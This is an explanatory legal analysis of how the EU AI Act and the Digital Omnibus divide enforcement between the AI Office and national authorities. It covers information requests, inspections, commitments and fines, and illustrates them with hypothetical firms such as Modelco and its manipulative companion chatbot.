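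The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's 3% ceiling for most breaches but below its 7% ceiling for prohibited practices. If the Commission had already fined OpenAI under the DSA for failing to deal with the risk to vulnerable users, the AI Office would have to consider that fine before setting its own for unlawful manipulation. The recital covers only penalties in a "final decision", so a DSA fine that OpenAI was still contesting in court might not yet reduce the AI Act fine.

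## A company that builds on or uses another firm's model

Most companies that work with AI build a product on another firm's general-purpose model or buy a finished product. National authorities normally supervise both kinds of company, even when the AI Office supervises the firm that sold them the technology.

Suppose Toolco, an Irish software firm, pays for access to Modelco's model and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants, which it sells to employers in Spain and elsewhere. A Spanish supermarket chain buys Modelco's own recruitment assistant instead. The two tools run on the same model and do the same job, but their providers have different supervisors. The examples below assume that the high-risk rules for recruitment already apply, as they will from 2 December 2027.

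### A tool built on a bought-in model

Toolco did not develop the model and does not belong to Modelco's corporate group, so national authorities supervise it as the provider of the tool, unless the tool becomes part of a very large platform.

Article 79 sets out what a national authority does about a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the Spanish authority suspects that Toolco's tool ranks women below equally qualified men, it checks the tool against all the Act's requirements. If it finds a breach, it must order Toolco to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If Toolco doesn't, the authority must restrict or ban the tool in Spain and notify the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the Spanish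 measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must ensure that the tool is suitably restricted in their own markets.

The authority can demand Toolco's documentation and the data it used to develop the tool. But if the bias comes from the model, those records may not explain it, because only Modelco knows how it trained and tested the model. Once the authority has made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3), which has a 30-day deadline. The authority may receive less than it asked for, because the AI Office decides what is relevant. It must keep what it receives confidential.

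Toolco may need some of the same information to meet its own duties. 高 (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) that the Commission has opened a channel for downstream providers like Toolco to complain if a model maker falls short on technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.

The 30-day route has no practical use yet because it covers only high-risk systems. In a presentation that the Council of the European Union circulated in December 2025, the Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

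### An employer that uses the model maker's tool

The AI Office supervises Modelco as the provider of the assistant, and the Spanish authority supervises the supermarket chain as its deployer. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. Other deployers "should remain subject to national supervision and enforcement", according to recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

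The division follows each company's duties. Modelco must design the assistant properly, test it, document it and write instructions for its users. Under Article 26, the chain must follow those instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the assistant and tell applicants that it is being used.

The AI Office is responsible for the case if the assistant disadvantages women because of the data Modelco chose, and the Spanish authority is responsible if the chain ignored the instructions and let the rankings decide who got an interview. But suppose the instructions tell employers to "review" the rankings without explaining how, and the chain's staff approve hundreds of them in an hour. The AI Office might find the instructions adequate, while the Spanish authority might find that the chain followed them and still failed to oversee the assistant. Article 75 requires the two authorities to cooperate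 but has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them.

A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, this happens if the chain sets up Modelco's general chatbot, which Modelco did not intend for recruitment, to rank applicants. The Spanish authority would then probably supervise the chain as both deployer and provider, because the chain, not Modelco, is the provider of the recruitment system. Article 75(2) requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose system of this kind breaks the high-risk rules.

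Some deployer duties already apply. According to 高, if the chain uses cameras that read shoppers' expressions to choose their advertisements, it must display a clear notice. The Spanish authority enforces that duty against the chain, regardless of who supervises the maker of the cameras' software.

### When the fault lies with the provider

Suppose the Spanish authority finds that the supermarket chain did everything required of it and that the assistant itself is biased. The authority cannot order Modelco to correct the assistant, because only the AI Office enforces the Act against Modelco. The authority can instead send the AI Office a request under Article 75(2a).

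The request must name the company and the authority making the request, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give the reasons for suspecting a breach. The authority sends it through Spain's single point of contact. Each member state designates one to deal with the public, the Commission and other member states. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not.

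If the AI Office takes up the case, it must report major developments to the single point of contact. Recital 34 lists the opening of proceedings, a fine, and the withdrawal or recall of the system as examples.

Article 75a(2) contains a much shorter clause on the same subject, which merely allows a national authority with "reason to suspect" a breach to ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The comparison of the two clauses below uses Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

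| | Article 75(2a) | Article 75a(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the request | "Well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach | "Reason to suspect" a breach |
| Required contents | Company, facts, provisions, reasons and requesting authority | None listed |
| Channel | Single point of contact | None specified |
| Deadline for a reply | Four months | None |
| Later reports | Major developments and outcome | None required |

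The shorter clause might describe the same request less fully, or it might create an informal way to raise early suspicions. Its lower threshold supports the second reading, since an authority could then pass on a concern before it had enough evidence for a formal request. But recital 34 mentions only requests made through the single point of contact, which suggests that the drafters intended only one procedure. An authority that wants a guaranteed reply should use Article 75(2a).

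That paragraph also appears to contain a numbering error. It requires national authorities to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a", but paragraph 1a deals with reports of serious incidents, and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b. That duty was numbered 1a in the Council's February draft, so the drafters probably forgot to update the reference.

Article 75(2a) requires the AI Office to answer, but not to investigate. It provides no appeal if the Office declines, and four months is a long time for applicants who lose jobs because of a biased ranking. In the meantime, the Spanish authority could share its findings with the chain and enforce Article 26(5), which requires a deployer to stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. This would protect the chain's applicants, but other employers could keep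 using the assistant until their authorities did the same or the AI Office acted.

### Access for fundamental rights bodies

A rejected applicant might instead complain to an equality body or a data protection authority. Article 77 gives these bodies access to information about the high-risk systems listed in Annex III when they need it to do their work.

The 2024 wording let these bodies request documentation and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, they must ask that authority for the documentation. The authority must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

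The new route covers "any information or documentation", whereas the old wording mentioned only documentation. It also makes one authority responsible for obtaining the material. But a slow market surveillance authority can now delay an equality body's case. Recital 36 reduces this problem by preserving any power to question companies directly under other laws. For example, a data protection authority can still demand records from the supermarket chain under the GDPR. An equality body with weak powers under national law will depend more on Article 77.

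An equality body seeking records about Modelco's assistant would probably need to approach the Spanish authority for the chain's records and the AI Office for Modelco's. The Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national body, so Article 77 does not clearly cover the AI Office. However, recital 33 gives the AI Office the same role and responsibility as such an authority, and the Commission accepted in its December presentation that the AI Office must observe the duties to cooperate with Article 77 bodies.

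### Duties between the AI Office and national authorities

Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to "cooperate actively" with the AI Office and give it the help it needs, including with inspections on their territory. They use their powers under the AI Act and EU product law, and follow their own national procedures. The duty in Article 75(1c) to help with access to a public body's data or AI system resembles a clause that Poland had proposed.

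The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf. Under Article 75a(5), the authority "may" do so, which suggests a choice, although the general duty to assist could make refusal difficult. Sweden had asked for an express right to refuse, modelled on a rule in EU product law that lets an authority turn down a request that would seriously impair its own work. Article 75 contains no such right. The AI Office does need an authority's agreement before it appoints that authority's staff as experts or investigators.

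In return, the AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls a system on that authority's market. Before taking Modelco's assistant off sale throughout the EU, it would have to notify authorities in all 27 countries. It only has to notify them. Other member states can formally object to a Spanish ban on Toolco's tool, but Article 75 gives them no equivalent right to object to the AI Office's measures.

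The AI Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", which leaves it to judge when consultation is needed. The February draft only allowed consultation, using the word "may". Austria asked for "shall", and the final text uses that word.

### How ready the member states are

These arrangements depend on national authorities. Countries had to appoint them by 2 August 2025, but some still had not done so by mid-2026. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's list included single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states. In a copy of the list from April, the Commission marked three of the eight, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption.

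The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, published a more detailed count. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess products before sale. Another twelve had appointed one of the two, published a bill or announced a plan. The remaining six had designated neither.

| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
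|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One designated, or plans announced | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The Commission's list understated progress. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had all designated their authorities by law or decree, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the EU's largest economies were still legislating. In June, Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament, and France had only a legislative proposal.

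The Danish case shows how uncertain such counts are. The institute relied on a law that named three supervisory bodies and took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated national supervision and that people had no way to file complaints. Both could be right if the 2025 law covers only part of the Act, such as the prohibitions, and not the transparency duties that began to apply in August 2026.

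The latest count, in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), found 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of 1 September. Two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms. Bulgaria still had no defined structure.

The figure of 41 is a weak measure of readiness. Ireland alone had designated 15 such authorities, so the mapping probably leaves out some sectoral bodies in other countries. The mapping also names lead bodies for Austria and Belgium, which had appointed none as of June. Either both countries appointed them over the summer, or the mapping includes bodies that their governments had chosen but not formally appointed.

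If the supermarket chain were Greek, no authority could have supervised its use of the assistant in June, and Greece had no single point of contact to send a request under Article 75(2a). All 27 countries had named their fundamental rights bodies, but in six countries these bodies had no national market surveillance authority to ask for documents. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that misses the deadline. In February, Ireland suggested considering Germany's idea of a later deadline or a pause before such proceedings.

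### The dispute over central supervision

One argument for central supervision is consistency. Without the AI Office's exclusive competence, 27 authorities could examine Modelco's assistant and reach different conclusions. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026), a survey of national AI laws since 2021, supports this concern. It argues that enforcement is now a bigger test of the EU's single market than differences between national rules. Recital 31 also refers to "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and to the reach of the systems concerned. In addition, the Commission already supervises Modelco's model, so it can trace a fault from the assistant back to the model without a request under Article 75(3).

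The Commission also argued that central supervision would need fewer people. In its December presentation, it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for the new work, 15 of them from internal transfers, compared with a total of 117 staff if the work stayed with member states. The Commission presented these estimates in support of its own proposal, before the changes to which systems the AI Office supervises. The saving is still plausible, because one team would replace many that each needed the same technical knowledge.

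The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects governments' written replies from February 2026. Few rejected central supervision outright. Germany supported it for the largest platforms and for systems from makers of the most powerful models, and acknowledged that it could reduce the burden on national authorities. Poland recognised its technical and organisational advantages.

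A common objection was that the AI Office might lack expertise. The Netherlands warned that it would sometimes not know the field in which a system operates and could burden companies unnecessarily. Germany did not want it to displace established supervisors, particularly in finance. In response, the final text makes exceptions for areas such as financial services and critical infrastructure, but not for recruitment. Judging a hiring tool requires knowledge of employment and discrimination law as well as of AI, and national bodies are more likely to have that knowledge.

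Germany also objected that the supervisor would depend on who developed the model rather than how risky the system was. For example, Toolco's tool and Modelco's assistant pose the same risk to applicants, but different authorities would supervise them. The best reply is that the AI Office has an advantage only in Modelco's case, where one company holds all the information. That justifies some difference in treatment, but it does not show that the AI Office should have sole authority.

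Austria argued that only an independent national authority should oversee AI in policing, migration, border control and democratic processes, and that the AI Office was not independent of political functions. It also wanted national authorities to keep enforcing the Act's prohibitions. The Commission had told governments in December that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so it is not bound by the same independence requirements. That answers the legal point but not Austria's underlying concern, because the AI Office is still part of a political institution. The final exceptions meet some of Austria's demands on policing and the courts, but the AI Office enforces the prohibitions against the companies it supervises.

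Other governments questioned the transfer of power itself. Estonia doubted that giving the AI Office exclusive competence was compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough on their own. It proposed limiting the AI Office to cross-border cases. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their EU headquarters, wanted the AI Office to act on platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not. It also urged caution until the EU could judge whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. The final text adopts neither proposal.

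The Netherlands had more success on deployers. It wanted, at a minimum, to keep them out of the AI Office's remit, partly because the AI Office might otherwise inspect government premises. The final text excludes all deployers outside the provider's own undertaking, including those on very large platforms. An advertiser that posts a deepfake on a platform therefore answers to a national authority for labelling it, unless the advertiser belongs to the platform's group.

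The Netherlands also feared a gap in enforcement if the AI Office declined to pursue a case that national authorities could not take up. The four-month deadline for a reply would show when this happens but would not prevent it. How often it happens will depend on the AI Office's resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the Commission in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Some countries have not appointed national authorities, so national enforcement is a doubtful alternative there.

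The Netherlands and Poland both expected the AI Office's share of the work to grow, but for opposite reasons. Poland thought a few large model makers might dominate the market and sell most AI systems themselves. The Netherlands expected general-purpose models to become easier for small organisations to develop. If Toolco trained its own model and switched its recruitment tool to that model, the AI Office would take over supervision of Toolco, even if the tool ranked applicants as before.

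## An AI Office investigation, from first request to inspection

Suppose Modelco, which is based in Dublin, also runs a companion chatbot on its own model. A user in Spain says the chatbot exploited his loneliness and talked him into spending his savings on paid messages. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation already applies, so the AI Office could investigate now, but a case about the high-risk duties for Modelco's recruitment assistant would have to wait until December 2027. The procedure is in Article 75a, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces in full.

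### How a case begins

The user can complain under Article 85, which is open to any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. He does not have to be a customer or prove a loss. The authority must take his complaint into account, but Article 85 gives him no right to a decision.

The Spanish market surveillance authority can also ask the AI Office to assess the matter, and if the request is formal, the Office must reply within four months. The Office can also act on its own initiative, for example after its staff read press reports or try the chatbot.

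To open a formal investigation, the AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that Modelco has broken the Act. The Act does not define the phrase, but it must mean more than a hunch and less than proof, since the investigation is meant to find the proof. One user's recollection of a conversation might not be enough, but saved transcripts or similar complaints from several countries probably would be. Once it opens the investigation, the AI Office must notify Modelco.

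The AI Office may decide not to open a case even when it has reasonable grounds. The Council of the European Union's first compromise text, from January 2026, would have required it to open one. The Council changed "shall" to "may" in its draft of 12 February, and the final text kept "may". Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the change as replacing an automatic obligation with a discretionary power.

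The main argument for a duty to open a case is that no other authority can take over a case the AI Office declines. But reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and with the 53 staff the Commission had estimated, the AI Office could hardly open a formal case over every plausible complaint. A duty might also have tempted it to find fewer grounds reasonable. Discretion is more workable, but it leaves individual complainants in a weak position. Article 75a contains nothing similar to the competition rules, under which the Commission must tell a complainant with a legitimate interest why it intends to reject the complaint, and the complainant can challenge a rejection in court.

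### What the AI Office can do before it opens a case

Article 75a(2) allows the AI Office to use its market surveillance powers, including requests for information and inspections, "even before starting an investigation". The threshold of reasonable grounds therefore protects Modelco less than it seems to. The formal opening matters more for what follows, because Modelco can offer binding commitments only during proceedings.

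An early inspection would still be risky for the AI Office if it had no real suspicion. EU courts do not allow the Commission to search a company in the hope of finding something, and a national judge may ask what grounds it has.

The Commission also began its first known AI cases by asking questions. Euronews reported on the incidents behind these cases in October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December and that formal probes could open that month.

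### Two kinds of information request

The AI Office might first ask Modelco how the chatbot responds when a user tries to stop paying, and whether the company has tested which messages keep people spending. It can put these questions in a simple request or in a decision.

Modelco may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the AI Office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A decision requesting information is binding, and the AI Office can fine Modelco for an incomplete answer as well as a false one. Both the request and the decision must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, but Article 75a sets no minimum period for replying. The AI Office must also send a copy to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, here Ireland.

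The rules are less clear about an incomplete reply to a simple request. Article 75a(3) requires the AI Office to warn the company only about incorrect or misleading information, but Article 75c(4) provides for fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" replies to any request. The narrower rule makes more sense, because a company that is allowed to refuse to answer should also be free to answer in part, as long as the omission does not mislead.

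Modelco can challenge a decision in the EU courts, but not a simple request, because a request imposes no obligation. The deadline still applies during a challenge unless the court suspends it, so Modelco might have to hand over the documents long before it learns whether the AI Office was entitled to them.

A simple request is quicker and less confrontational, and a company that wants to appear cooperative will usually answer it. The AI Office is more likely to issue a decision if it expects resistance or if Modelco has already given an evasive reply.

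### Training data, source code and explanations

Some of the evidence may be in the data Modelco used to develop the chatbot. Article 74(12) of the Act, included in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. This access can be remote, for example through an application programming interface, which lets one program query another.

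Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Both paragraphs cover only high-risk systems. They would apply to Modelco's recruitment assistant from December 2027, but not to a companion chatbot that is not high-risk. For the chatbot, the AI Office would have to rely on its general power to demand technical data and on Article 75a(6), which lets it order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it.

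That is probably enough to obtain training data, because Article 74(12) expressly leaves the general powers under product law intact. It is less certain to be enough for source code, because Article 74(13) contains no such reservation and it would be strange if an authority could obtain a chatbot's code more easily than that of a high-risk system. But it would also be strange if, as the stricter reading implies, the AI Office had a weaker claim to the code when it suspected a prohibited practice, the most serious kind of breach, than when it was checking a recruitment tool. The Commission has separate powers to demand access to the underlying model.

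An order to explain the system could be more useful than access to the code, which alone would reveal little about why a large language model wrote a particular message. Modelco's engineers could show officials which instructions the chatbot receives about paying customers, how the company measures its success and what changed before the complaints began.

Article 75a(6) also allows the AI Office to order a company to keep data and documents. If Modelco deletes conversations after 30 days, most of the evidence could disappear while the two sides argue about access, so the AI Office would do well to issue this order early. It can probably do so before opening an investigation. The sentence about using powers at that stage does not mention paragraph 6, but paragraph 6 does not require an open investigation.

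The AI Office can appoint independent outside experts and auditors to help it, as well as staff from national authorities. In investigations of AI models, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires officials to consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not cover investigations of AI systems, for which Article 75a requires only that outside experts be independent.

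The Council's February draft would have required the Commission to adopt detailed rules on its powers to investigate AI systems. The final text provides for further rules only on limitation periods and access to the AI Office's file, so much of the practice under Article 75a will have to develop case by case.

### Remote and on-site inspections

If Modelco's answers are incomplete or implausible, the AI Office can inspect the company remotely or in person. The Act does not define "remote inspection". For a chatbot, it could mean that officials in Brussels log in to Modelco's internal systems and examine records while an employee answers questions by video.

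During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records and data, and ask staff for explanations. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, a power the Council's February draft did not list. The visit can be unannounced, because the product-law power that Article 75a applies covers unannounced inspections. Officials must tell the provider the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines, and that it has the right to go to court.

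Officials can inspect only premises in the EU. If Modelco's Dublin office handled only sales and its engineers worked in California, officials could enter the Dublin office but not the California laboratory. They would have to rely on remote access and written requests, as they would with many of the largest AI companies.

Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its representative is based (Article 75a(4)). If officials planned to search a Modelco office in Madrid, they would have to inform the Irish authority but not the Spanish one. They would probably contact both, since they might need help in Madrid.

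If Modelco refuses to let the officials in, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a judge to authorise such a visit, the AI Office must apply for authorisation, and it may do so in advance if it expects resistance.

### What a national judge may check

The judge must promptly check that the planned coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, given the subject of the investigation and the documents the AI Office supplies. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company was involved.

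The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's case file. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

Suppose the AI Office wants police to force open Modelco's office and copy every employee's laptop because the chatbot does not disclose that it is a machine. The judge could refuse because the suspected breach is easy to see from outside and the measure is far out of proportion. In the manipulation case, the judge could not refuse just because another written request might have produced the same documents.

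The judge has to assess whether the force is excessive while accepting that the inspection should take place. This distinction is difficult to maintain because EU courts assessing proportionality normally ask whether a milder measure would have worked, which is very close to asking whether the inspection is necessary.

The rule comes from competition law. In *Judgment of the Court* (2002), known as *Roquette Frères*, the EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Communities, held that a national judge must be able to verify that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but cannot insist on seeing the evidence in the Commission's file. The Commission has to explain its suspicions in enough detail for the judge to check those grounds. National judges are likely to read Article 75a the same way because its wording is so similar.

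### The powers borrowed from product law

Many of the AI Office's powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product checks (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated text). The Omnibus takes its list of powers from Article 14(4) of that regulation and its list of corrective measures from Article 16(3). The table shows the powers and the provisions that adapt each one for the AI Office.

| Article 14(4) | Power | Special rules for the AI Office |
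|---|---|---|
| (a) to (c) | Demand technical documents and data, supply chain details and information on who owns a website | Article 75a(3) |
| (d) and (e) | Inspect without notice and enter business premises | Article 75a(4) |
| (f) | Start an investigation on its own initiative | Article 75a(2) |
| (g) | Require a company to end a breach or remove a risk | Article 75c(3), after a finding of non-compliance |
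| (h) | Ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a product if the company fails to act | Article 75(1d), on notifying national authorities first |
| (i) | Impose penalties | Article 75c |
| (j) | Obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them | None in Articles 75 to 75d |
| (k) | Have online content removed, require warnings or restrict access to a website, if nothing else can eliminate a serious risk | None in Articles 75 to 75d |

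Point (j) suits chatbots particularly well. Officials could open accounts under false names, pose as lonely customers and record how the chatbot responds when they say they can no longer afford it. Modelco would not know it was being examined, and officials would see the product as its users do. Article 74(5) allows authorities to use this power remotely.

The corrective measures in Article 16(3) are much more severe. The AI Office can require a company to:

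- bring a product into compliance
- keep it off the market
- withdraw or recall it immediately and alert the public
- destroy it or make it inoperable
- add warnings
- meet conditions before offering it
- alert the users at risk

Some of these measures fit software awkwardly. The AI Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as taking back or disabling a system already supplied to deployers. People who use Modelco's chatbot privately are not deployers, so "recall" does not quite describe switching it off for them. An order to make the chatbot inoperable would have that effect.

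It is also unclear how early the AI Office can order such measures. Read literally, Article 75a(2) lets it use all its borrowed powers, including withdrawal, before opening an investigation. But in the product law, the measures follow a finding that a product breaks the rules or may endanger users' health or safety, a condition the Omnibus does not expressly adopt. Modelco could reasonably argue that the condition still applies and that the AI Office must normally establish a breach under Article 75c first. The case for earlier action is strongest where the chatbot poses an urgent danger, for example by encouraging users to harm themselves.

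### The limit in recital 33

The powers borrowed from product law overlap with the more detailed rules in Articles 75a to 75c. Recital 33, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, therefore says that the AI Office "may not circumvent" the conditions on a specific power by relying on a related general one. For example, it could not use product law to demand Modelco's documents without stating the purpose of the request or the right to challenge a binding decision. It also could not use product law's broader rule on entering premises to search an office outside the EU.

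Where the new articles do not add detail to a general power, the AI Office may use that power as it stands. The recital gives the corrective measures in Article 16(3) as an example. By the same reasoning, the Office should also be able to carry out undercover testing. Modelco might object if officials used reverse-engineering to reconstruct code they could not have demanded. The objection would be weak if they had only recorded the chatbot's answers, since any customer could do the same.

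The Council's February draft put this limit in the article itself, giving the AI Office the general powers "save where the relevant type of power is specified and framed" in the new provisions. The final Article 75a omits those words, so the limit appears only in the non-binding recital. The change may make little difference, because courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one, but Modelco would have had a stronger argument under the draft.

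### How far the likeness to competition inspections goes

Agence Europe compared the inspection powers in the February draft to those in competition law, under which the Commission has made unannounced visits to companies suspected of price-fixing for decades. The table compares the EUR-Lex texts of the Omnibus and Regulation (EC) No 1/2003, the main EU law on competition investigations.

| | AI Office, Article 75a | Competition inspectors, Regulation 1/2003 |
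|---|---|---|
| Enter premises, copy and seal records, question staff | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect remotely | Yes | No express power |
| Search the homes of managers and staff | No | Yes, if a judge authorises it first |
| Interview willing witnesses outside an inspection | No express power | Yes |
| National authority to inform beforehand | The one where the company or its representative is based | The one where the inspection takes place |
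| Consult that authority before ordering an inspection | No specific duty | Yes |
| Judge's review | Whether measures are arbitrary or excessive | The same, and whether the decision is authentic |

An AI Office investigation most resembles a competition investigation once officials are inside the building. The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), revised in March 2024, describes how a competition inspection works. A company may call its outside lawyers, but inspectors can enter without waiting for them and will accept only a short delay before examining records. They can search servers, laptops and phones, including private devices that staff use for work, if found on the premises. They can also require employees to block user accounts or disconnect computers from the network. If they run out of time, they can take a copy of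 the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and continue there, with the company invited to attend.

Modelco's lawyers could reasonably use the note to prepare, although it does not apply to the AI Office. Article 75a gives officials similar access to "books, data and other material", but does not explicitly state a duty to help them search a computer system.

It is less certain whether Modelco could withhold legal advice. The Council's February draft would have barred the AI Office from demanding documents covered by legal professional privilege, which protects certain communications between lawyers and clients, or by the equivalent protection for journalists. The final articles omit this clause. Modelco could still claim privilege, because recital 33 requires the AI Office to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU courts recognise privilege in competition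 cases. Those courts do not extend it to advice from in-house lawyers.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to evidence. Competition inspectors usually look for records of secret contacts between companies, which the people involved have good reason to hide or destroy. The AI Office can observe much of a chatbot's behaviour from outside, and its inspectors will not find the cause of a fault in a surprise visit if Modelco's own engineers do not understand it. A visit would be most useful for finding out what the company knew, for example from internal messages warning that the chatbot was pressing vulnerable people to spend. For most other questions, the AI Office will probably learn more from tests, data and explanations.

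Competition inspectors reimburse a company, on request, for the materials used to make copies for them. The AI Office, by contrast, can under Article 75a(1) charge a company the full cost of supervision and enforcement connected with a breach, including staff and technical resources.

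## Commitments, fines and the company's rights of defence

Suppose the AI Office investigates Modelco's companion chatbot and finds internal messages showing that Modelco tuned it to sound hurt whenever a lonely user stopped paying. The case can end with binding commitments from Modelco, a decision that it broke the Act, or closure. Articles 75b to 75d, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, cover all three outcomes and Modelco's rights during the proceedings.

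### Promises in place of a penalty

Modelco might offer to stop asking users for money for 30 days after they decline to pay, cap each user's monthly spending and send usage logs to the AI Office every quarter. If the AI Office thinks these commitments would ensure compliance, it can make them binding under Article 75b and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Modelco would then pay no fine for its past conduct.

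The article closely follows the clause on commitments in Regulation 1/2003, the competition law whose inspection rules resemble the AI Office's. In competition cases, the Commission accepts commitments without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the same is true here, Modelco would also avoid an official finding of manipulation, and the Spanish user who lost his savings would have no ruling to rely on if he sued to get them back.

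Under competition law, the Commission must also publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before it accepts them, and a recital discourages accepting commitments when the Commission intends to impose a fine. Article 75b places neither constraint on the AI Office, so it could settle even a case about a prohibited practice without asking outsiders whether the commitments would work. Asking them would still be useful, because former users, for example, may know ways around a spending cap that officials have missed.

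The AI Office can reopen the case if Modelco breaks its commitments, if Modelco gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if there is a "material change" in any of the facts behind the decision. For example, if Modelco had submitted tests on ordinary customers but left out the results for people who had told the chatbot they were depressed, the AI Office could reopen the case even if Modelco had kept all its commitments.

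A material change will be harder to identify. AI companies often replace their models within months, and a new model may pressure users in ways the old one did not. If the AI Office accepted the commitments because of tests on the old model, the replacement probably counts as a material change. Commitments that describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as a ban on payment requests after a refusal, should last longer than those tied to a particular version.

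The AI Office can reopen a case on its own initiative or "upon request", and Article 75b does not limit who may ask. A consumer group with evidence of broken commitments could ask, and so could Modelco if a change in its product had made a commitment pointless.

Breaking a commitment is a breach in itself, with a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office would only have to prove that Modelco broke its commitment, which is much easier than proving manipulation. It could also reopen the original case and seek the higher fine for a prohibited practice.

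If the commitments are too weak to ensure effective compliance, the AI Office must reject them in a reasoned decision when it concludes the proceedings. Modelco might therefore receive the formal reasons only at the end, when it is too late to improve its offer, though it would normally learn of the problem earlier through informal talks.

Commitments work best when both sides know how to fix the problem and officials can check that the company has done so. They would protect Modelco's users sooner than a contested decision, which could take years to get through the courts. But they would leave the meaning of "manipulation" unsettled for every other company, so the AI Office has good reason to take at least some early cases to a full decision.

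### Preliminary findings and the decision

If there is no settlement, the AI Office must send Modelco its preliminary findings before deciding that the company broke the Act. In them, it must explain the measures it is considering or thinks Modelco should take. For example, it might conclude that the hurt tone exploited lonely people and propose that Modelco remove it within a month.

Article 75c sets no deadline for Modelco's reply, but Article 75d(1) applies Article 18 of the EU's general law on product checks, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. Article 18 also requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision. Ten working days would be very little time to respond to a file of several thousand chat logs, and Modelco could argue that its general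 rights of defence, which Article 75d(2) protects, entitle it to longer.

Before ordering any measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with Modelco, in which the company can still offer commitments. A settlement is therefore still possible after Modelco has seen the preliminary findings and can judge how strong the case is.

If the AI Office concludes that Modelco broke the Act, it must adopt a decision of non-compliance. That decision "may be accompanied" by a fine, so the AI Office could establish a breach and order a remedy without fining the company.

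Where relevant, the decision must also order Modelco to comply within a reasonable period and to explain how it intends to do so. Once Modelco has made the changes, it must describe them to the AI Office. If the AI Office finds no grounds for a non-compliance decision, it must close the proceedings with a decision that takes effect immediately.

### How high a fine can be

When the AI Office fines a company, it applies the same Article 99 limits as national authorities do. For most companies, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for smaller firms.

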